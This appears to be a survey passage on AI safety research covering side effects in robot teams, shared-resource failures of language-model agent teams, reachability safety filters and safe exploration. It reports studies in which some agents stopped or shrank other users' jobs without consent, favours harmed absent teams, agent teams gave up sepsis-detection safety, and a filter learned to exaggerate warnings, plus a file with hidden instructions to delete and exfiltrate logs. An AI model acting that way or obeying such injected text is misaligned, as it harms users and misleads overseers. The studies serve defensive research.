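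They tested the method with teams of up to 100 robots in three simulated worlds: the warehouse, a seabed where robots collecting chemical samples could damage coral, and a kitchen where robots had to keep ingredients away from the garbage bins. In the main comparison, half of the robots planned again. The method reduced the joint penalty more than two alternatives did. One penalized each robot for the difference its own contribution made, and the other was an adapted version of the considerate agent of Alamdari and colleagues. With 100 robots, the basic method took about 4 minutes on the seabed, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

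The penalty in these simulations grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. If both constants in the formula are 1, the first robot in a corridor adds 0.69 to the penalty, while the eleventh adds only 0.09. This case is closer to the vase example than to the well example, because one robot leaving a crowded corridor makes little difference. That may be one reason why penalizing each robot for its own difference did worse.

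Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran a trial with two real wheeled robots, on a floor plan that made some side effects unavoidable. Without any penalty, about 40 per cent of the states the robots entered had side effects, compared with 10 per cent with the trained model and 47 per cent with the considerate agent's reward. The trained model's improvement is large, but the trial had only two robots and one map.

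Robots can also coordinate directly, without a central program that divides the blame among them. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) group robots that can jointly cause harm. Each group learns Q-values for its combined actions, using a model of which combinations people approve of. At every step, each robot lists the actions that are nearly as good as the best one for its own task. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination of these actions that does the least harm, a type of problem called distributed constraint optimisation.

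In one set of experiments, six robots pushed boxes, and neighbouring robots made a loud noise if they pushed at the same time on certain floors. In another, five painting robots could crowd a narrow corridor. The method caused fewer side effects than versions in which the robots didn't coordinate. Because the robots choose their actions together, they can take turns in the corridor, which is hard to achieve with fixed penalties for each robot.

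Choudhury and colleagues' method requires the designer to know in advance which robots interact, and the robots to observe their neighbours and communicate while they work. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of optimisation becomes intractable in large problems. Choudhury and colleagues also assume that harm follows immediately, so their method wouldn't suit delayed harm, such as a well that runs dry the next morning. Both methods put the robots' tasks ahead of avoiding side effects, as the single-agent method with slack does. For serious harm, it is therefore safer to block the joint action outright.

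### Language-model agents with different users

The robots in these experiments had a program or a learned model that recognised joint harm, but agents built on language models often share a resource without one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The scenarios didn't let every user get everything they wanted, but left room for compromise.

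In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI models overnight. In another, four programmers wanted their bug fixes included in a release before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. The agent succeeded if it booked the urgent patient in time and found the other patient a new appointment. The table shows the results for two Claude models, in teams whose agents could message each other.

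| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared budget, Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

The budget and release figures are shares of the best possible result, and the clinic figures are success rates when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

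The shared budget is like the well. Larger teams spent more of it on jobs that never finished, and this was strongly associated with their lower scores. Many agents also did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

Some agents harmed other users directly by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score than other runs of the same scenario, so a check on the group's total score would have missed the harm to these users.

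In the fourth setting, assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In nearly every team run that led to an order or booking, the agent that made it had been sent the request. But that agent had received the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

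Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a check that blocked an order until the agent had read its waiting messages. With it, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of the reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although adding a lead helped Claude teams with the shared budget. The check doesn't need to measure harm, because it only ensures that the agent knows what the others want before it commits them.

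The single agent has an advantage in this comparison because it sees every user's request in one place, but missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end. Stricter instructions to book urgent patients and act on information from other callers raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

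People outside the group may have no agent in it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents did favours for one another on tasks where a favour could be safe or harmful, and 43.7 per cent of those favours harmed an absent team.

### When safety is everyone's job

Agents can also do harm together when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In this task, missed cases were fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The researchers ran most combinations of model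 and arrangement about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the safety goal was to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A designer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

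Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders at emergencies. Each programmer kept to its own part, so the team was less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem after noticing it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

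The sepsis case has the same structure as the well case if one proper test would have exposed the problem and led to a repair. Any of the programmers could then have prevented the harm. Beckers and colleagues allow a failure to act to be a cause, so on their account each programmer's failure to test caused the harm. This suggests that making one agent responsible for the whole program should be enough to prevent such harm.

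The experiments mostly support this. Telling the manager to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped on the sepsis task but was uneven for Opus 4.7 and 4.1. The most reliable arrangement was to have a safety lead and also have the manager give every programmer a written description of what the whole system had to achieve. This brought every model's sepsis results back into the range of a single agent. It did nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

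Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either. All the models were from the Claude family, so it isn't yet clear whether a safety lead would help teams built on other models.

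## Keeping out of states from which failure cannot be avoided

With an impact penalty, a large enough task reward can outweigh the damage. Control engineers usually make avoiding serious harm a hard constraint instead. The designer specifies the failure states, such as two cars touching, and a program computes the set of states from which the agent can still avoid them. A safety filter then keeps the agent in that set.

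A safety filter can guarantee that a particular thing survives if its model of the world is correct, but it protects only what somebody has specified. It does not stop a robot from driving through a vase that nobody listed. An impact measure doesn't need a list of failures, but it can't guarantee that any particular thing survives.

### The margin and the value

The designer describes failure with a margin function $h(s)$, which is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. For a car, $h(s)$ could be based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin alone doesn't show whether failure is still avoidable. A car heading straight towards a wall one metre away at motorway speed has a positive margin but is certain to crash.

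The value $V(s)$ also takes the future into account. It is the smallest margin the agent will ever have, starting from $s$, if it does its best to stay away from failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, give the standard equation for it:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. Unlike an ordinary value function, which adds up rewards, this function keeps only the worst moment, so no number of safe steps can make up for a crash.

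Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase, and its margin $h(s)$ is the number of squares it can move forward without reaching the stairs. At each step, it can change its speed by one square per step before it moves. At a speed of 3, the quickest stop takes it forward by 2 squares and then by 1. If it has 5 squares left, its margin falls to 3 and then to 2, so $V$ is 2. If it has only 2 squares left, $V$ is −1, so it can no longer avoid falling, even though its margin is still 2.

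The safe set contains every state in which $V(s) \ge 0$. Engineers call the remaining states the backward reachable set, because they find them by working backwards from the failures. (This kind of reachability concerns failures that the agent can't avoid, whereas relative reachability concerns options that it keeps.)

At each step, the filter works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the filter predicts the next state $s'$.
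2. If $V(s') \ge 0$, the agent carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest $V(s')$.

If the robot has 5 squares left and proposes to keep its speed of 3, it would end up 2 squares from the edge at that speed, where $V$ is −1, so the filter makes it brake. With 6 squares left, the filter allows the same proposal because the robot could still stop on the last square. Every state in the safe set has at least one action that leads to another state in the set, so a robot that starts there never falls, whatever actions its own program proposes.

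The filter also avoids the stepwise inaction baseline's problem on a winding road, because $V(s)$ assumes the best possible steering from now on rather than no steering, and the filter can take over the steering when necessary.

### Uncertainty as an opponent

Predictions of the next state are seldom exact. Engineers represent whatever they can't predict as a disturbance $d$, which can take any value within a stated range, and treat it as an opponent that is trying to cause a failure:

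$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_{a} \min_{d} V(s')\right\}$$

The next state $s'$ now depends on $d$ as well as on $a$. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the disturbance has an advantage because it is chosen after the action and can react to it. The agent needs an action that works against every possible $d$.

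Suppose the floor near the staircase may be wet, so the robot can slide one extra square on each step in which it moves. Stopping from a speed of 3 may then take 5 squares instead of 3. The robot has to start braking earlier, even if the floor turns out to be dry.

This method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that replaces the equation above when time is continuous. It needs no probabilities because the result holds for every disturbance in the range. The result is not guaranteed if the floor is more slippery than the designer allowed for.

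### The gap behind another car

Another agent can also be the opponent, and the result then depends heavily on what the designer assumes that agent might do. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, both at 20 m/s. The follower takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| What the leader may do | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|
| Hold its speed | 0 m |
| Brake at up to 4 m/s² | 4 m |
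| Brake at up to 10 m/s² | 25 m |
| Stop dead | 45 m |

The follower travels 20 metres while reacting and $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 45 metres if the leader stops instantly. A leader that brakes at 10 m/s² travels $20^2/(2 \times 10) = 20$ metres before stopping, which reduces the required gap to 25 metres. The cars and the road are the same in every row.

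Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a general formula, which also allows for a follower that is still accelerating when the leader brakes:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ are the cars' braking rates. If the rear car might be accelerating at 2 m/s², the gap increases from 25 metres to 31.25 metres.

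The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is enough when the leader has the stronger brakes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a follower with better brakes can hit the leader before they stop, even if it would have come to rest behind it. In the second row of the table, for example, the leader needs 50 metres to stop and the follower only 45, so the formula gives a gap of zero. But the leader starts braking a second earlier, and the cars come 4 metres closer together before the follower is the slower car.

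### The price of assuming the worst

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that if a designer chose the last row of the table for certainty, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Even then, on a road with several lanes, a car with others on all sides couldn't prevent one of them from swerving into it. If the filter allows for every possible swerve, $V$ is negative throughout ordinary traffic, and the only safe policy is not to drive.

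One alternative is to predict how the other agent will behave. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes research on filters that adjust their assumptions as a robot becomes more or less certain about a person's behaviour. The filter's guarantee then depends on how accurate the prediction is. For example, a follower that has watched the leader brake gently for an hour might assume a limit of 4 m/s² and close the gap to 4 metres. If the leader then brakes at 10 m/s², the cars collide after about 0.9 seconds, before the follower has begun to brake.

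Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead divide responsibility among drivers. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into rules such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. A driver may assume that others behave reasonably, and regulators would define reasonable behavior by setting limits such as the hardest braking to expect. A car that keeps its distance and brakes in time will never hit a car ahead that stays within the braking limit. If everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions. If the car ahead brakes harder than the limit, this guarantee no longer applies and the cars may collide.

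This division also simplifies the calculation. Each neighbour sets only an upper limit on a car's acceleration, so the car can calculate the limit for each neighbour separately and use the lowest, which satisfies them all. That wouldn't work if the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, because it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

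Robots that share a workspace may have no such rules. In *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) treat every other robot arm as an opponent and assume nothing about its policy. Each arm plans its own movement, such as carrying a cup upright, and checks the plan against the worst that each of the other arms could do. It still needs to know the others' exact positions and how they can move. Because it checks the other arms one at a time, it could miss cases where it can dodge either of two neighbours but not both at once.

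### When the state has many dimensions

The direct way to compute $V$ is to divide the state space into a grid and apply the equation repeatedly at every point. With 100 values per variable, the three variables in the car example (the two speeds and the gap) give a million points. Six variables give a trillion points, and a walking robot may need several dozen variables. Each added variable multiplies the work by 100, so exact computation soon becomes impossible.

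Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate $V$ by reinforcement learning in a simulator, often against a second network that plays the disturbance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues did this for a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The opponent could push any point on the robot's body in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if a corner of its body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials. With a filter that stepped in only at the edge of the learned safe set, it stayed safe in 38 per cent.

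That filter did badly because it waited until the last moment, when even a small error in the learned value was enough to cause a fall. It also kept switching between the robot's own policy and the fallback, so the robot hardly moved forward.

A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It is a function $B(s)$ that is zero or positive only in states that aren't failures, and for which the agent can always find an action satisfying

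$$B(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(s)$$

for some fixed $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an agent at $B = 10$ can lose at most 2 in the next step and 1.6 in the one after, so it slows down as it approaches the boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's own proposal that satisfies this condition.

Engineers have usually designed $B$ by hand from known equations of motion, but it tends to cover only part of the true safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that $V$ can serve as $B$, which covers the whole set. They also learn a score for each combination of state, action and disturbance, as in Q-learning, so the filter can check the condition without the equations. With this filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials and kept walking. The opponent in those trials was a trained network, so a different kind of push might still knock the robot over.

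Oh and Lidard, with colleagues, tested a similar filter on 83 people in a racing simulator. Compared with having no help, the filter made drivers safer and more satisfied without making them feel less in control. Compared with a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, it made them feel more in control and more comfortable, and was at least as reliable.

### What is lost when the value is learned

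The guarantee depends on $V$ satisfying its equation exactly in every state. A trained network satisfies it only approximately, so its safe set may include states from which failure is certain. Researchers also use a discounted version of the equation to make training stable, which changes its solution slightly.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that two conditions restore the guarantee for a system without disturbances. The filter must never accept an action in a state that has already failed, and every action it accepts must lead to a state in which it would accept another. The researchers use an optimisation program to search for violations and retrain the network on any it finds.

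A filter that accepts nothing passes both tests, and repeated retraining can push a network toward accepting nothing. On each of four small control problems, an ordinary network ended with a verified safe set of size zero. A network that Li and colleagues designed for the purpose kept verified sets with sizes between 0.47 and 0.69. It had only 2,560 parameters, and the state and action together had at most six dimensions, so this is still far from verifying a safe set for a walking robot.

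Testing is a poor substitute for proof when failures are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that the driving would have to be repeated after any change to the car's planning software. A simulator may not help, because it can accurately predict the accidents of one driving policy and still leave out an odd manoeuvre by another policy that confuses human drivers.

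### Failures that a camera can see

A robot that works from camera images has no short list of positions and speeds from which to calculate a margin. It may instead use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how an action will change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures in the latent state, then learns $V$ inside the world model's predictions. The method can therefore filter out failures that are hard to write as equations, such as a spill. The latent state in its experiments had 544 numbers, too many for an exact solution.

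Some methods also make it easier to specify which failures to avoid. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) turns a user's remarks into new failure states while the robot is working. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter that takes the constraint as text. A user can then protect the vase with a sentence, but only if they notice that it needs protecting.

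World models introduce their own errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that they can hallucinate in situations their training data didn't cover, and a filter that relies on these predictions may approve a disastrous action. The latent state can also leave out information the filter needs.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this omission in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal with a block placed at random in the way. They compared three filters. One used the latent state of an ordinary world model, another used a world model that had also learned to predict safety, and the third had a separate network trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 per cent of unsafe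 actions.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same output for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the camera images, but the latent state didn't record it. The separate network's filter was correct for both scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

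Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate network reduced this to about 7 per cent. The first two filters met the overall limit of 2 per cent while accepting far more of the unsafe actions that involved the block, so a filter can have an acceptable average and still fail to detect one kind of danger. The limit also applies only to random actions like those in the data, and a planner's actions may differ.

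An action that is safe for one robot can be unsafe for another with longer arms. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter on four two-armed robots, giving it information about each robot's shape. The filter reduced collisions on a fifth robot that it had not trained on.

### Filters for language-model agents

Some researchers apply barrier functions to the text that a language model writes. *BarrierSteer* (2026) notes that the formal guarantees of such functions hold only under suitable assumptions. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), failure means that the text crosses a toxicity threshold. Neither of the two filters tested let any text cross it. A standard barrier let the text come within 0.080 of the threshold in the median trial, while a stricter one kept it 0.340 away but intervened about 56 times as strongly. These margins measure the toxicity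 of the text, but an agent can also do harm with polite text.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin by what happens in the world. In one test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars, and the margin $h(s)$ was the budget minus the cart's total. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout, so if it removed cheap ones first, failure could become unavoidable before it reached checkout. A small language model trained on this value succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five before the training. The larger GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without special training.

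In another test, language models steered a simulated car from a written description of the road. Pandya and colleagues compared their filter, which was trained on long-term consequences, with one that stopped the model whenever it predicted an immediate failure. Stopping the model didn't increase the number of safe arrivals, because a moving car still needs steering. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much either, because the second filter had learned to recognise actions that fail at once, and by then it was often too late to recover. Their own filter intervened earlier and achieved the most safe arrivals with all three models it guarded. When it drove the car by itself, it arrived safely 77 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a filter that could read the car's exact position.

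They also tested a filter that could only advise a simulated human driver. With one kind of driver, the filter's advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 45 to 64 per cent. Another driver listened only to urgent warnings, so the filter learned to stress the danger and write in capital letters. The margin does not reward honest advice, so a filter with this objective might learn to exaggerate.

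Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their training needs a simulator that reliably shows whether an action ends in harm, and many office tasks have none. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses records of past work instead. An engineer reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether it has confirmation. The engineer also lists the possible results of each kind of tool call, but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

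In this method, the opponent is the agent itself. The program calculates the highest probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps, over every agent that takes only permitted actions and every set of probabilities $P$ that fits the records:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a}\,\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

$V$ is now a probability of harm, so lower is better. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has handed control to a person. The program forbids actions one at a time until $V$ for the starting state falls below a chosen limit. The calculation covers every agent that obeys the filter, so the owner does not have to repeat it after replacing the language model.

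Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using records of 4,000 runs by an agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method treated unseen dangers as impossible, certified a risk of zero, and failed against an adversarial agent every time. The new filter treated actions missing from the records as having the worst possible outcome, and it stopped the adversary while forbidding only 4.2 per cent of the combinations of state and action.

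They then tested the filter on a scripted agent and three small Qwen models, each at two settings. In some runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and send them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, compared with up to 85 per cent of an agent's runs without it. One model's success rate rose from 3 to 39 per cent because, after the filter blocked a premature action, the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

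The guarantee requires the chosen facts to capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. If a second agent edits the same files, for example, the facts may have to include what it has done. Baheri and Wei checked their choice by testing whether earlier states helped to predict the next one. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected the gap in four of the seven cases it could examine. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete.

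## Learning by trial without unacceptable errors

A reinforcement learner finds out what its actions do by taking them. In a board game, a mistake only loses the game, but a robot that discovers the edge of a staircase this way has to fall down it at least once. If the robot knows nothing about its surroundings, no algorithm can guarantee its safety, because its first step in any direction could be fatal. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the world works.

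Every method of safe exploration therefore relies on some knowledge of danger that the agent didn't gain from its own accidents. This knowledge may take the form of a belief about the terrain, a designer's list of harms, an assumption that nearby places are alike, a finished safety program, or a simulator or person that bears the consequences. The methods also define "safe" differently, so "safe learning" can mean quite different things from one method to another.

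### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as being able to return. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake was final. A crashed helicopter breaks that assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only in ways that keep its chance of getting home at or above a level $\delta$, whenever someone recalls it:

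$$\Pr_{P \sim \beta}\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T\big) \ge \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $s_T$ is where the agent is when the recall comes, and $\pi_r$ is the policy it then follows to get back. The belief $\beta$ is the agent's probability distribution over the possible sets of transition probabilities $P$.

This belief is the prior knowledge, and it has to connect what the agent can see with what it hasn't tried. Otherwise the agent could recognise a pit only by falling in. In one of their gridworlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. Suppose the way back from a lower square crosses a square the agent can't see yet, and one of the five equally likely heights would block the route. The step down is then safe with probability 0.8. An agent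 with $\delta = 1$ refuses, while one with a low enough $\delta$ goes ahead.

Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works well enough across all the worlds the agent considers possible, because an agent can know that a way back exists without knowing which way it is. For example, if a valley has two exits and one leads to a trap, an agent that can't tell them apart is certain that a safe route exists but has only an even chance of choosing it.

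Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The paper replaces the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. The agent may then reject some safe trips, but if its belief is right, it won't accept one that falls below $\delta$.

They tested this in a simulation of a Mars rover, using satellite measurements of a 2 by 1 kilometre area. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

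| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution can speed up learning when a mistake ends the experiment. But with a requirement of 100 per cent, the rover couldn't explore at all. It learned the most with a 30 per cent risk, which the owner of a single rover might not accept.

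*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the agent learn the way back instead of relying on a belief about the terrain. It trains one policy for the task and a second, the reset policy, that earns reward for restoring the starting state. Before the agent acts, the program checks the reset policy's Q-value for the action. If this value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the Q-value estimates the probability that the agent can undo the action. If the reset policy keeps failing, a person has to restore the scene by hand.

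In simulation, a robot arm learning to push a puck reached the same reward as with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. Both still needed a person to reset them sometimes because, as Eysenbach and colleagues explain, an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also counts every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

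An agent that can return to its starting point can still do damage along the way. A rover that crushes an instrument and then drives back to base meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition.

### A budget for errors

A designer can instead put a cost on each kind of error and limit the total. This gives a constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write as

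$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \le d$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $C$ is the cost of a step and $d$ is the budget. The prior knowledge is the cost function. It tells the agent what an error is, but the agent still finds out where errors happen by making them.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. One policy scrapes a wall ten times in every run, at a cost of 1 each time. Another drives perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and hits a person in the remaining one, at a cost of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 10, so both satisfy the limit. If the designer raises the cost of hitting a person to a million, the budget still permits it once in 100,000 runs. Discounting makes this worse, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step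 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start.

Many algorithms for this problem use a penalty whose weight adjusts itself during training, and they can be expected to meet the budget only at the end. Achiam and colleagues try to meet it after every update:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect both.
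3. Make the change that promises the most reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within $d$ and the new policy stays close to the old one.
4. If the policy is over budget and no such change exists, make the change that lowers the cost fastest.

They prove that the cost after an update is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ limits how far the policy may move in one update. The number $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the values that Oh and colleagues used when they tested this algorithm, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If an unsafe step costs 1, the total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.07.

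The algorithm did much better in practice than this bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots, including a humanoid, and the cost settled near its limit early in training. A self-adjusting penalty often overshot. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. A four-legged robot had very high costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

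Recent benchmarks show that overshooting is still common. *CRAX* (2026) measures how far each method exceeds its budget during training and at the end. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to respect a speed limit, every method but one went over budget during training, although all of them were within it by the end. One method, P3O, overshot by more than the whole budget on average. Most results cover only the finished policy, and such results would have made these methods look equally safe.

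Sometimes the errors continue after training. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a simulated car trained for one or two million steps with a self-adjusting penalty still had a catastrophe rate of 13.2 per cent and a violation rate of 20.8 per cent. Adding signals from a model that interprets images brought the rates to 12.7 and 19.8 per cent, but the paper doesn't report this as a detectable improvement.

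These figures are hard to compare because the definition of a violation varies widely. In its tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, *SB-TRPO* (2025) counts it as a violation to touch a hazard, move one, leave a safe region or, in some tasks, go too fast.

The same trade-off appears when developers train language models on human feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds to the objective a barrier term that grows without bound as the policy approaches its budget. With high probability, every policy the method tries during training stays within the budget, including those tried only to gather information. A self-adjusting penalty produced a more helpful model, but some policies exceeded the budget during training.

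### Assuming that nearby places are alike

An agent can judge a place it has never visited if it may assume that conditions change gradually. Suppose a robot has to cross a frozen lake in a straight line. It needs ice at least 8 centimetres thick and can measure the ice only where it stands. Its designer expects a thickness of 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, and expects the thicknesses at two points $x$ and $x'$ to have the correlation

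$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

with a length scale $\ell$ of 10 metres. Points 1 metre apart then have a correlation of 0.995, and points 30 metres apart have one of 0.01. A model of this kind, in which the unknown values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, is called a Gaussian process. After one exact measurement $y$ at the shore, where $x' = 0$, the estimate for a point $x$ metres out has the mean and standard deviation

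$$\mu(x) = 10 + \rho\,(y - 10), \qquad \sigma(x) = 5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The robot treats a point as safe if the lower confidence bound $\mu(x) - 2\sigma(x)$ is at least 8.

1. Before any measurement, the bound is $10 - 2 \times 5 = 0$ everywhere, so the robot may not go anywhere. Somebody has to supply a safe starting point, such as a spot at the shore that a person has checked.
2. At the shore, the robot measures 20 centimetres. The bound is now 14.1 at a distance of 5 metres, 8.1 at 10 metres and 6.1 at 12 metres, so the safe region ends just beyond 10 metres.
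3. The robot walks to 10 metres and measures 16 centimetres. The two readings together extend the safe region to about 16 metres. If the second reading had been 9 centimetres, the region would have ended less than a metre further on.

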